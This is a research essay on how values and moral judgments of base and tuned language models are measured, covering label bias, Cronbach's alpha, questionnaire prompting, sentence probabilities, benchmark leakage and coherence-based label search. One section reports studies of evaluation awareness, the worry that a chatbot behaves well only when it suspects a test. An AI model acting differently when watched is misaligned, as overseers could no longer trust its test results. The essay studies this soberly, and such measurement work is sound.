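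Label bias alone could produce such a score. A model with no opinions and an A-bias of 0.17 would give an answer 67% probability when it was labeled A and 33% when it was labeled B. Moore and colleagues report an order bias only in smaller models, which counts against this explanation, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found substantial A-bias in every model they surveyed. Publishing the direction of each answer alongside the divergence would help show whether label bias explains the score.

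An experiment on a different subject suggests that the worry is justified. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared models' answers to paraphrased questions about cause and effect. Most of the purely pretrained models had low divergence between paraphrases, below 0.15, yet the correlation between their answers averaged less than 0.2. The base version of Qwen-7B was among the less consistent models by divergence, at above 0.5, but it was the only one that largely preserved the order of its answers, with a rank correlation above 0.73.

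A habit of saying "yes" can also raise consistency scores. In Moore and colleagues' dataset, "yes" means support for the topic in 94% of the questions on uncontroversial American subjects such as Thanksgiving, compared with 65% on controversial ones. A model that always said "yes" would therefore look more consistent about Thanksgiving than about abortion. The researchers found that models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics. Shared opinion is a natural explanation, but the wording of the questions could account for some of the difference.

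The opposite error is also possible, because the scoring can make reasonable views look inconsistent. One question asks whether euthanasia should be legal, and another asks whether people could misuse it if it were. Many supporters would answer "yes" to both, but the scoring counts the first answer as support and the second as opposition. The tuned model may look inconsistent on euthanasia partly because it distinguishes between questions that the base model treats alike.

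### Cronbach's alpha and the PaLM study

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), a psychometric study of Google's PaLM models, seems to contradict the finding that base models are consistent. In the study, 18 models took a 300-item personality questionnaire, rating each statement on a five-point scale. Personality traits aren't values, but the statistical problem is the same.

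Psychologists check such questionnaires by looking at how people's answers vary together. Someone who enjoys parties more than average should also be more talkative than average. To get this kind of variation from a single model, the researchers wrote 1,250 versions of the prompt by combining 50 short self-descriptions, five introductory phrases and five wordings of the rating scale. One description is of someone who works in an animal shelter and loves mushroom ravioli. The researchers instructed the model to answer in a way that matched the description.

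Cronbach's alpha summarises how closely the answers to the items vary together:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ²/σ_X²)

Here k is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance of scores on item i, and σ_X² is the variance of the total score. If people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the variance of the total is much larger than the sum of the item variances, and alpha approaches 1.

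If two items each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8, the total has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6, and alpha is 2 × (1 − 2/3.6) = 0.89. If the items are unrelated, the total has a variance of 2 and alpha is 0. If their covariance is −0.2, the variance of the total falls to 1.6 and alpha is −0.5. A negative alpha means items intended to measure the same trait tend to move in opposite directions.

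For the 62-billion-parameter PaLM base model, alpha was 0.67 for agreeableness, 0.57 for extraversion, 0.10 for neuroticism, −0.35 for openness and −0.55 for conscientiousness. All five were below the 0.70 that Serapio-García and colleagues required. Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned model of the same size, scored between 0.84 and 0.96. The base model also failed a separate check, because its scores on the long questionnaire had an average correlation of only 0.05 with its scores for the same traits on a shorter one. The average for Flan-PaLM was 0.87.

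Both studies tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model. Moore and colleagues found it more consistent than its chat version, while Serapio-García and colleagues found its reliability unacceptable. The conflict therefore isn't due to PaLM being an unusual model.

Both findings can hold because a low divergence requires answers to stay the same when the wording changes, while a high alpha requires them to change together when the description changes. A model that gives much the same answers to every prompt will therefore have a low divergence and a low alpha.

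The PaLM base model seems to have behaved in roughly this way. On the shorter questionnaire, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of its scores were identical for each trait, so at least half of the 1,250 prompts led to the same score. With so little variation, small chance differences in the scores can give alpha almost any value. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) also found that alpha failed as a measure for models whose answers to a questionnaire about emotions hardly varied.

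Three invented models show what this leaves undecided. Each answers a set of questions about euthanasia, with the options shuffled, under many personas.

| Invented model | Divergence between paraphrases | Alpha across personas | Adjusted support for euthanasia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits every question evenly | 0 | Undefined | 0.5 |
| Supports euthanasia whatever the persona | 0 | Undefined | 0.9 |
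| Follows each persona's opinion | 0 within a persona | High | Depends on the persona |

The adjusted response separates the model with no opinion from the one with a firm opinion, which divergence and alpha can't do. Alpha gives the highest score to the model that follows its persona, but a model could do that just by knowing how different people answer. The PaLM base model's poor alphas are good evidence that it didn't play the 50 characters coherently, but much weaker evidence about any leaning of its own.

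A high alpha does not guarantee that a trait exists either. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) points out that simulated people can produce a high alpha because they are stereotypes, whose answers to different items move together and show little of the variety found in real respondents. Response habits, such as agreeing with everything, can also produce a high alpha. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) examined how well questionnaires separate a trait from such habits, for instance by including items where agreement indicates less of the trait. Models appeared less consistent on questionnaires that separated the two better, with a correlation of −0.95. For people, the correlation was only −0.41, and their answers remained fairly consistent on the questionnaires that separated the two best.

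*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a questionnaire designed for language models. The answers were internally consistent, with alphas between 0.93 and 0.97, but there was still a gap between the models' self-reports and their behavior.

### Later tests with shuffled options

These findings about base models are dated. The census study covers models from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and PaLM is from 2022. Later researchers shuffled the answer options for newer, mostly instruction-tuned models and found that larger models do respond to the content of the questions.

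The most thorough example is *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), which gave the 62 propositions of the Political Compass to eight tuned models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. The Political Compass is an online test that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The study sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other prompt features. It also reversed the answers, the labels or both, so that a preference for a label or position would cancel out. Its "base" condition is a prompt without a persona, and it tested no base models in the sense used here.

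A fixed order can be misleading. In the test's standard order, a model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 4.36 toward the authoritarian end of a scale from −10 to 10, and 0 on the economic axis. Averaging over the reversals would put it in the centre on both.

A score in the centre is also ambiguous, so Debevc and colleagues counted how often a model's most likely answer to each proposition pointed in the libertarian-left direction. A model whose answers don't depend on the content would score exactly 50%. The smallest Gemma model, with 1 billion parameters, scored 50% on both axes, but its most likely answer was "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" nearly 80% of the time. Its strong answers cancelled out, so the central score doesn't make it a centrist. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model pointed in the libertarian-left direction about 70% of the time,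 and the share rose with size in both model families.

A persona prompt telling the 27-billion-parameter model to answer as a centrist made its answers milder, but they mostly stayed on the same side. The share of "strongly" answers to economic propositions fell from 61% to 21%, while the share pointing left fell only from 71% to 64%.

Shuffling the options doesn't remove every format bias. A model that always agrees will still agree whatever their order, just as the early OLMo model would probably have kept predicting "no" to the Swiss questionnaire. On the Political Compass, agreeing counts in the same direction on 31 of the 43 social propositions, so a model that always gave the same answer could score 72% in one direction. Debevc and colleagues corrected for this by scoring the two groups of propositions separately and averaging the results, which gives such a model a score of 50%.

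Recent work confirms that testers still need these precautions. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the response scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale, in models built on a small instruction-tuned one. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that telling a model that the options are in random order doesn't remove order bias, and neither does asking it to reason first. It recommends rotating the options, which takes one prompt per option, so a question with four options needs four prompts instead of the 24 required to try every order.

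We have much less evidence of this kind about recent base models. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) had base and tuned models rate descriptions of people on a numbered scale, with the labels in the original and the reversed order. The base models gave far more invalid answers than the tuned ones, and often listed several options instead of choosing one. Haller and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by putting answered questionnaires in the prompt, and found that base models' political scores then varied less than those of tuned models. The lower variation could again reflect a steady leaning or a weak response to the questions. We can't assume that today's base models answer as evenly as GPT-2 did, or that they share the leanings of tuned Gemma models.

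### Is consistency necessary or sufficient?

A model can answer consistently without holding a value, as Moore and colleagues say. It may split its answers evenly, habitually say "yes", or draw on its knowledge of what most people think. The same problem affects any search for moral judgments that relies on finding a coherent set of labels, since the labels may be coherent for some other reason.

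A disposition or tilt requires consistency only in the overall direction of a model's answers. If a model favours euthanasia in this sense, its answers should favour it more often than not across paraphrases and orderings of the options. If the leaning disappears when the tester averages over these changes, it is weak at best, unless a strong format bias is hiding it. Individual answers can still vary a great deal. Model 2 in the first table changes from 0.9 to 0.3 when the options switch places, but its average of 0.6 still leans toward agreeing.

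A model can have a value without answering consistently across a topic. People who support legal euthanasia can also worry about its misuse, and a model's leanings could be just as specific. Agreement between a model's multiple-choice and open-ended answers would be evidence of a value, but disagreement might be due to a problem with either format.

A low divergence should therefore be given little weight until the tester has shown that the answers favor one side. To show this, the tester can report the adjusted response for each question, including questions where "yes" means opposition, and count how often the answers fall on the same side. A model that gives euthanasia 55% support every time favors it weakly but consistently, while a model that alternates between 55% and 45% favors neither side, even though the divergence between its answers never exceeds 0.007 bits.

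## How the prompt and the way of reading the answer change the result

Shuffling the options leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, and with a base model, the rest of the prompt largely determines whether an answer comes next and whose answer it is. The Swiss questionnaire on which an early OLMo model always predicted "no" is part of Questionnaire Modeling, a method that tries to address both problems at once.

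### Questionnaire Modeling

Haller and colleagues took their questions from Smartvote, a Swiss service that matches voters with candidates. Before the 2023 national election, candidates answered 60 questions about policy and said how far they agreed with seven broader statements, such as that a child is best off if one parent stays at home full-time. The researchers used the answers of 192 candidates who won seats, reduced them to "yes" or "no", and proceeded as follows:

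1. They wrote out one politician's 60 policy answers as a conversation in which a user asks and an assistant replies.
2. They added one of the seven statements as the last question.
3. They took the model's probability for "yes" as a share of its total for "yes" and "no".
4. They repeated this for every politician and averaged the results.

The bias score compares this average with the politicians' real answers:

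Bias = average predicted probability of "yes" − share of politicians who said "yes"

Personalisation accuracy is the share of politicians who gave the answer the model rates as more likely. A tester needs to measure both this and bias, because two models can have the same bias but different accuracy. Suppose half of a parliament agrees with a statement. One model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the politicians who agree and 0.3 for those who don't, while another gives it 0.6 for everyone. Both average 0.6 when the true share is 0.5, so both have a bias of +10 percentage points, but the first model predicts every politician's answer correctly and the second only half of them.

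The answered questions make the results steadier. Without them, the tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered "no" to the claim that innocent individuals need not fear state security measures, but "yes" when the claim was instead about a person who has not committed any crime. The base version gave neither answer. Across 50 paraphrases of each statement, the standard deviation of the tuned model's bias score averaged 23.3 points without the answered questions and 16.2 with them. The base model averaged 4.6 with them and usually gave no score without them.

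The OLMo base model has the lowest figure, 1.9 points. After the researchers dropped neutral answers, each model had 1,222 predictions to make, and OLMo base predicted "no" every time. Its tuned version predicted "no" 1,156 times. According to a footnote, the base model no longer always said "no" when the researchers removed some of the 60 examples from the prompt. This dependence on the prompt is strong evidence against reading the model's answers as opposition to everything. The full prompt may have been longer than the passages the model was trained on, although removing examples changes the prompt's content as well as its length.

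### The examples supply opinions too

To test what the examples contribute, Haller and colleagues replaced the politicians' answers with random ones. The base models stayed about as steady as before. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model, the standard deviation was 4.3 points with real answers and 4.0 with random ones. Random answers teach a model only that the next word should be "yes" or "no", so most of the steadiness must come from the format.

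The random answers changed which way the models leaned. The same base model's bias score changed sign on whether to strengthen environmental protection at the cost of growth. The last example in the prompt had an especially strong influence. In the standard order, that example asks whether Switzerland should return to strict neutrality, so a politician's view of economic sanctions may affect what the model predicts about childcare.

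The central difficulty in questioning a base model is that it rarely gives an answer a tester can score unless the prompt includes examples, and those examples convey opinions as well as a format.

Averaging over many respondents is supposed to cancel out the opinions in the prompts, because left-wing and right-wing answers pull the prediction in opposite directions. If the respondents represent a population and the model follows each of them faithfully, its average prediction will match the population's average answer, and its bias will be zero.

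Any bias that remains is a deviation from that population. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.6 for everyone would have a bias of +10 points in a parliament where half the members agreed and −10 in one where 70% did, even though its answers were the same. Averaging also can't remove the effects of features that all 192 prompts share. They all imply a Swiss politician filling in a questionnaire, in English translation, and use the tuned models' chat layout, even for base models. Haller and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They define bias as relative to context and doubt that a model has a single inherent bias.

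The study's most striking comparison between base and tuned models is on the statement about stay-at-home parents, where the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model had a bias of +21.0 points and its tuned version −26.5. These biases are measured relative to the 29.9% of politicians who agreed with the statement, so the average probability for "yes" was about 51% in the base model and about 3% in the tuned one. Since 51% is hardly support, the change in sign doesn't show that instruction tuning turned a supporter of stay-at-home parenting into an opponent. The tuned model's personalisation accuracy was 70.1%, exactly what it would have scored by predicting "no" for every politician.

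Tuning clearly changed the result from near-indifference to a flat "no", rather than reversing a conviction. Not every tuned model gives a flat "no", however. The tuned Llama with 405 billion parameters had a bias of only +2.2 points on this statement and predicted 90.2% of the politicians correctly.

The 70-billion-parameter base model's predictions for "yes" stayed near the middle, averaging 55.2% with a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 41.0 for the tuned version. Its average bias, ignoring the sign, was about the same as the tuned model's (9.2 points against 9.4), but its personalisation accuracy was only 54.5%, against 83.9%. Predicting each statement's majority answer for everyone would have scored 61.6%. The base model's low bias therefore comes largely from keeping its predictions close to 50%. Its small shifts can still carry information about the politicians that the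 average conceals. On redistributing wealth, for example, the answer it rated slightly likelier was right 82.0% of the time.

### Sentence probabilities and prompted answers

A tester can instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to whole sentences. The model then doesn't have to answer a question, so it doesn't need examples showing how. Questions with right answers are the easiest way to check whether this method gives the same result as a prompt.

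*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) compared sentence probabilities with answers to prompts, using about 2,000 sentences arranged in pairs, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". It tested base and tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral, Falcon and MPT. The base models gave the more plausible sentence a higher probability in 71% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and sentence set. Falcon and MPT did no better than chance with any of the prompts tried. A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that Falcon and MPT couldn't tell a plausible event from an implausible one.

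Mistral's results on pairs like the nanny and the boy show how much depends on the prompt:

| Readout | Chance | Mistral base | Mistral tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | 50% | 82% | 73% |
| "Which sentence is more plausible?" (1 or 2) | 50% | 63% | 84% |
| "Is this sentence plausible?" (yes or no, both sentences right) | 25% | 14% | 46% |

Tuning improved the prompted answers but made the sentence probabilities somewhat less accurate. If a tester had compared the base and tuned models using only one of these readouts, whether tuning seemed to help or harm would have depended on which one they used.

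Those models are small and old by now. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on 95 models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, using nearly 89,000 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets. They had another model turn each option into a statement, so that a question about what clouds form became several sentences, each ending in a different answer. They took the statement with the lowest perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of its token probabilities, as the tested model's answer. For the prompted version, they gave the tested model the question with all its options and asked for the letter of the correct one.

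Accuracy measured by sentence probability rose slowly with model size and was about the same for base and tuned models, while prompted accuracy rose steeply. Small models often scored lower when prompted than by sentence probability, but large models scored far higher. Prompting became the more accurate method at a smaller size in tuned models than in base models.

The result seems to depend on whether the prompt includes the question and its alternatives, rather than on whether researchers read probabilities or generated text. In a control experiment with 51 models, Bondielli and colleagues also scored the probability of each option as a continuation of the full question, with all the options listed. These scores rose with model size much as the prompted answers did, and the two slopes did not differ significantly. Option probabilities are therefore similar evidence to prompted answers,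 while the probability of a sentence standing alone is a different kind of evidence.

Bondielli and colleagues suggest that tuning mostly improves the link between the probabilities a model assigns and the answers it gives, and changes the probabilities themselves much less. If that holds for values too, a leaning that appears in prompted answers only after tuning may already have been present in the base model. But they scored each readout on questions that all have right answers. A question about stay-at-home parenting has no right answer, so the same scoring can't show which of two conflicting readouts is correct.

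Sentence probabilities also have weaknesses that matter more for values than for facts. Kauf and colleagues mention earlier findings that people tend to write down what is new or unusual and leave out what everyone knows. Few people write that it is wrong to rob a blind man, so a low probability for that sentence would be weak evidence of the model's judgment. Small differences in probability are also unreliable. In most of the models Bondielli and colleagues tested, the best and second-best statements had almost the same perplexity, so a slight change in wording could reverse their order.

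Pairing opposites can make a prompt less sensitive to habits of wording. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) describes a way to do this for grammar and meaning. The tester asks a yes-or-no question about a good sentence and about a bad one. The model passes if "yes" to the good sentence and "no" to the bad one are together more probable than the reverse.

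The same calculation could help elicit values. Suppose a model almost always outputs "no", giving "yes" a probability of 0.05 for "Stealing is wrong" and 0.02 for "Stealing is fine" (invented figures). The probability of "yes" to the first and "no" to the second is 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049. The probability of the reverse is 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019. The model's probabilities therefore favor the view that stealing is wrong, even though "no" is the more likely answer to both statements.

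OLMo base might have had leanings of this kind even though it answered "no" 1,222 times. The published results can't show whether it did, because Haller and colleagues looked only at the ten most likely next tokens and counted a "yes" outside those ten as zero. Pairing each statement with its opposite would not remove every confound, since the two can differ in how familiar they are.

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) gives the most direct guidance on choosing a readout. It compared test set-ups on 26 base models with 2 billion parameters each, in four languages, and checked the results on three larger models. For the small models, the most informative set-up had the model complete a text and used the probability of each answer, corrected for its length in characters. Multiple choice became more informative as performance improved. Five solved examples worked better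 than none, and several prompts worked better than one. These recommendations also rest on ordinary benchmarks. In a test of values, solved examples can teach the model which opinion to give, a risk that doesn't arise in arithmetic.

### Role, framing and pressure in Qwen2.5-32B

A prompt can influence the answer in still more ways when it asks a model to decide between two values. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios that set one value against another. They took the values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten, which includes power, security, hedonism and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). In one scenario, a country plans a project that would secure its regional dominance but devastate its downstream neighbours' environment.

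The paper's main experiments cover ten tuned models. An exploratory appendix compares the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B by giving both the same prompts and scoring their outputs with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In the first test, the model answered as a supporter of the value in question, as a supporter of the competing value, or with no assigned role. For all ten values, both versions of the model expressed the value most strongly when answering as its supporter and least strongly when answering as a supporter of the competing value. The base model could therefore adjust the values it expressed to fit a role before any instruction tuning. We would expect this from a model that predicts many personas, and it isn't evidence for either side in the dispute over whether base models have values of their own.

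The second test invited the model to criticise a value. GPT-4o rated the response from −2 (critical of the value) to +2 (supportive). The base model scored −0.67 for power and +0.15 for universalism, and the tuned model scored −1.35 and +0.58. Both models leaned the same way on each value, but the tuned model's scores were further from zero. Because the test invited criticism of both values, the difference between their scores is better evidence of a leaning than either score alone. Bias in GPT-4o for or against these values could still have affected its ratings.

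In the third test, the model had to choose at once, with no compromise allowed. The researchers measured how much each value rose or fell in priority compared with the ordinary version of the scenario:

| Value | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Power | +2.97 | +0.77 |
| Stimulation | +0.39 | −0.49 |
| Hedonism | +0.30 | −0.96 |
| Conformity | −1.34 | +0.40 |
| Universalism | −1.87 | +0.07 |

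A rise of 2.97 is very large when the underlying ratings run from 1 to 6. Part of the contrast with universalism comes from the method, because the priorities are relative, so changes across all ten values must add up to zero, and some scenarios set power directly against universalism. Even so, the base model moved toward power far more than the tuned one did.

This could be a latent preference for power that tuning suppresses, but the wording of the prompt suggests another explanation. The prompt puts the model in charge of a crisis, warns that delay may cause "total systemic failure", and has it defend its decision as a "necessary evil". Text that begins like this often comes from a thriller in which the person in charge takes control and overrides objections. A base model could predict that scene without favouring power in other contexts. Testing the same conflicts in calm but equally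 binding language would help tell these explanations apart. Zhang and colleagues varied the intensity of the pressure and found similar shifts, but only in Qwen3-Max, a tuned model.

The paper calls the comparison preliminary because it covers only one model family, Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 is also an awkward choice for studying base models, since its pretraining reportedly included instruction data. A base model with less exposure to instructions might respond differently to a role, or give no usable decision.

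### A test as a kind of document

Every test question is part of a recognisable kind of document, which affects the result, and the crisis prompt is an extreme case of this.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four recent base models on ordinary benchmarks by giving them a few solved examples and a new question, then letting them keep writing after they had answered. After answering an algebra question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next three questions of the same exam, in order, with their options and correct answers. None of these appeared in the prompt. On a set of programming problems, it reproduced a typo from the original.

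Across the whole test, ERNIE wrote out 96% of those programming problems and 85% of the questions in a science quiz, with their answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did so for 9% of the programming problems and none of the quiz questions. The researchers conclude that ERNIE had the test sets in its training data, and it is hard to see how else it could have reproduced the typing error.

They tested no questionnaires about values, but the same thing could happen with those. Well-known questionnaires are available online, sometimes with a scoring key or other people's results. A base model that has seen one might continue it with the answers that usually accompany it. Recital is possible even with the Swiss questionnaire, because Smartvote published the candidates' answers, but it seems less likely there, since the prompts named no politician and used an edited English translation.

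Letting the model keep writing after its answer is an easy check that would also suit value tests. If the model goes on to write a scoring key, the tester knows what kind of document it was completing.

The type of document a question appears in can change the model's answer, even when the model has never seen the particular test. Take the question "Is it acceptable to lie to spare a friend's feelings?" In an ethics exam, the likely continuation is the answer an examiner would mark as correct, perhaps the one that a named theory implies. In a survey, it is one respondent's opinion. In a list of prompts for testing chatbots, it may be a cautious reply in a chatbot's style, or the next prompt on the list. Since one model could produce all three, a leaning found in only one type of document may come from that type of document rather than from the model's values.

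For this to happen, a base model has to detect what kind of text it is given. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of this in the activations of Olmo 3 at several stages of training. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluation. They defined a direction as the average difference in activations between the two versions, then tested whether it separated questions from an honesty benchmark from real users' messages to a chatbot.

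Test questions could be distinguished from ordinary messages in the base models, though only in some layers. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test question looks more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary message. Chance is 0.5, and the best layer scored above 0.7. The separation became clearer after supervised fine-tuning. But the base models almost never mentioned being tested. A judge found any hint of it in 0.5% of outputs from the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.9% from the 32-billion-parameter one. After fine-tuning, the figures were 3.7% and 3.4%.

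Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, got a similar result with 444 safety prompts, mostly harmful requests and attempts to get around a chatbot's restrictions. At the last pretraining checkpoint, about 1.2% of the model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test. The rate was much higher during fine-tuning, and they trace most of the increase to the training data. For prompts also used in the next training stage, 21% of the fine-tuning responses, written by another chatbot, mentioned a possible test.

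If a base model's output doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that the model treats a test like any other text, because its training data may contain few documents in which anyone remarks on being tested. I found little other work on this question in base models, and both of these studies use Olmo 3, whose midtraining data contains billions of tokens of questions and answers.

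There is also some doubt about what such directions detect. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on a tuned Llama model in the usual way, with benchmark questions and ordinary chatbot requests. When she had the ordinary requests rewritten in benchmark format, the probe classed 94.5% of them as evaluations. Rewriting them in a formal academic tone had almost no effect. This criticism applies less to Heidari and colleagues because they built their direction from matched pairs, but their test prompts still differed in topic, style and length.

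Recognising a test's layout isn't the same as recognising an evaluation. This is a serious objection for someone worried that a chatbot behaves well only when it suspects a test. But with a base model, recognising the layout is enough to distort the result. A numbered question with lettered options leads the model to predict the kind of answer that usually follows such questions, whether or not it represents the idea of being tested.

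Devbunova's rewriting method could help test values. A tester could present the same dilemma as an exam question, a survey item, a letter to an advice column and a conversation between friends, without specifying a persona. A leaning that appeared in all four would be much harder to attribute to the type of document than one that appeared only in the survey.

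## Moral judgments found by searching for coherent labels

Most of the tests above ask a model one question at a time. Another approach takes a batch of statements and searches for the set of "true" and "false" labels that the model can best predict from one another. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their version Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It is attractive for studying values because it needs no human labels. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to moral questions and concluded that base models have latent capacities for moral reasoning.

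### How the search works

Each item is a claim followed by "I think this Claim is", which the model completes with "True" or "False". A set D of labelled claims gets the score

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

The main term is mutual predictability:

P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, D \ (xᵢ, yᵢ))

To compute it, the program puts every labelled claim except one into the prompt as a solved example, adds the remaining claim xᵢ, and reads off the probability of its label yᵢ. It does this for each claim and adds up the logarithms. The penalty for contradictions is

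I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

where c is 1 if two labels contradict each other and 0 otherwise. The weight α usually starts at 50.

With n claims there are 2ⁿ possible sets of labels, far too many to try, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It draws a claim, which may already have a label, and assigns the label that the model finds more likely given the others.
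3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It accepts the change if U rises. If U falls by d, it accepts with probability exp(−d/T).
5. It returns to step 2.

The search occasionally accepts a worse score, which lets it escape from a bad set of early labels. T falls as the search goes on, in a technique called simulated annealing. With Wen and colleagues' settings, the search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 at the first step, and about a 1% chance at the 2,000th.

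They illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (making faulty code pass its checks) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Suppose the search starts by randomly labeling claims 1 and 4 as true. These labels fit together badly, so the model gives each a probability of only 0.3 given the other (all probabilities in this example are invented). The score is 50 × 2 × ln 0.3 = −120.4.

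The search then draws claim 2, and the model gives "True" the higher probability, which contradicts the label on claim 1. One repair keeps claim 1 true and makes claim 2 false. If each of the three labels then has a probability of 0.4, the score is −137.4. The other repair makes claim 1 false and claim 2 true. If each label then has a probability of 0.85, the score is −24.4. This is the higher score, so the search adopts the second repair, which corrects its earlier error on claim 1. Finally, it draws claim 3 and labels it false.

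The finished labelling competes with others:

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the rest | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.80 | 0 | −44.6 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | 4 | −14.3 |

Labelling everything true gets the best score, because identical labels are easy to predict and the penalty for contradictions is tiny beside the weight of 50 on predictability. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so they added the repair step. The exact reverse of the sensible labelling also scores fairly well, since "the worse option is always true" is a pattern too. It scores lower than the sensible labelling only because of the model's understanding of "harmless".

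The labels can then serve as examples in a prompt or as data for light tuning. After fine-tuning on ICM's labels, Llama models scored 77.0% at judging solutions to school mathematics problems and 90.9% at spotting common misconceptions. Fine-tuning on the correct labels gave 78.1% and 92.0%.

### Results on moral benchmarks

Alizadeh and colleagues ran the search on three benchmarks with four base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B.

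The Commonsense Norm Bank, which accompanied *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), contains about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments on claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." On a sample of 2,024 claims, ICM's labels matched the human labels at least 81% of the time for every model. Without the search, the small Llama base model scored only slightly above chance and the large one scored about 75%. The chat versions did better than the base models but worse than ICM, even when their prompts included human-labelled examples.

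ETHICS, introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), contains short scenarios grouped by moral theory. The gains differed greatly between groups. On commonsense morality, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% for the small Llama and from 67% to 96% for Mistral. On utilitarian items, where the model has to pick the more pleasant of two experiences, accuracy rose only from 52% to 60% for the small Llama and from 49% to 60% for Mistral.

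The third benchmark combines 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people, giving 8,094 claims such as "women have the right to equal pay". A model makes an error when it denies a group a right. The average error rate was 11.97% for base models, 9.85% for chat models and 4.1% for ICM.

The human-rights result is the hardest to interpret. One claim is that people from North Korea have the right to leave any country, including their own. Answering "False" counts as bias, but it is a defensible description of conditions in North Korea. Errors were much rarer when the claims said that people *should* have each right, which suggests that some of the original errors came from judging whether people have these rights in practice. But in that version "True" is always the correct answer, so a model that agreed with everything would get a perfect score.

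ICM also has a built-in advantage on this benchmark, because the batch repeats each right for 213 groups and mutual predictability is higher when near-identical sentences get the same label. The benchmark is meant to measure whether groups are treated alike, so the improvement is real in that sense. But the search could produce it by copying the majority answer for each right, even if the model has no leaning toward equality.

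### From the scores to latent moral reasoning

The argument for latent moral reasoning runs roughly as follows:

- ICM's labels match human judgments much better than the base model's ordinary answers do.
- Nobody gave the search those judgments, so the match must come from the base model.
- Matching human judgments on thousands of varied claims takes moral reasoning.

The comparison with ordinary answers is not quite fair, because ICM uses a batch of labelled examples while the base model gets a single question. The single-question prompt also casts the base model as an assistant, so the persona may differ. To test how much examples help by themselves, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, put a few examples with random labels into the prompt, on the same kinds of task as Wen and colleagues. This closed between 53% and 93%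 of the gap between single-question prompting and prompting with many correct labels. For judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, one randomly labelled example brought the model within a percentage point of the accuracy it reached with correctly labelled examples.

They also found that the original ICM prompts ended in a stray space, after which Llama models tend to predict numbers instead of words. Removing the space raised single-question scores a little and scores with random examples more. If Alizadeh and colleagues reused that format, their base models' scores are somewhat too low.

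This objection counts against ICM more than against the claim about base models. If random labels are enough to bring out good answers, the model must already have been able to give those answers. Wen and colleagues also found that scrambling ICM's labels while keeping their overall accuracy the same made them work worse as examples, which is evidence that coherence contributes something beyond format. But the moral benchmarks have no random-label baseline, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 65% to 86% is due to the search.

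It is also unclear how reliable the search is. Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official code with the original settings on the helpfulness task. The labels reached about 75% accuracy, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had finished a batch of 256. Someone without correct labels to check against wouldn't know when to stop. Alizadeh and colleagues evidently had no such collapse on the Norm Bank, since all four models ended above 80% accuracy.

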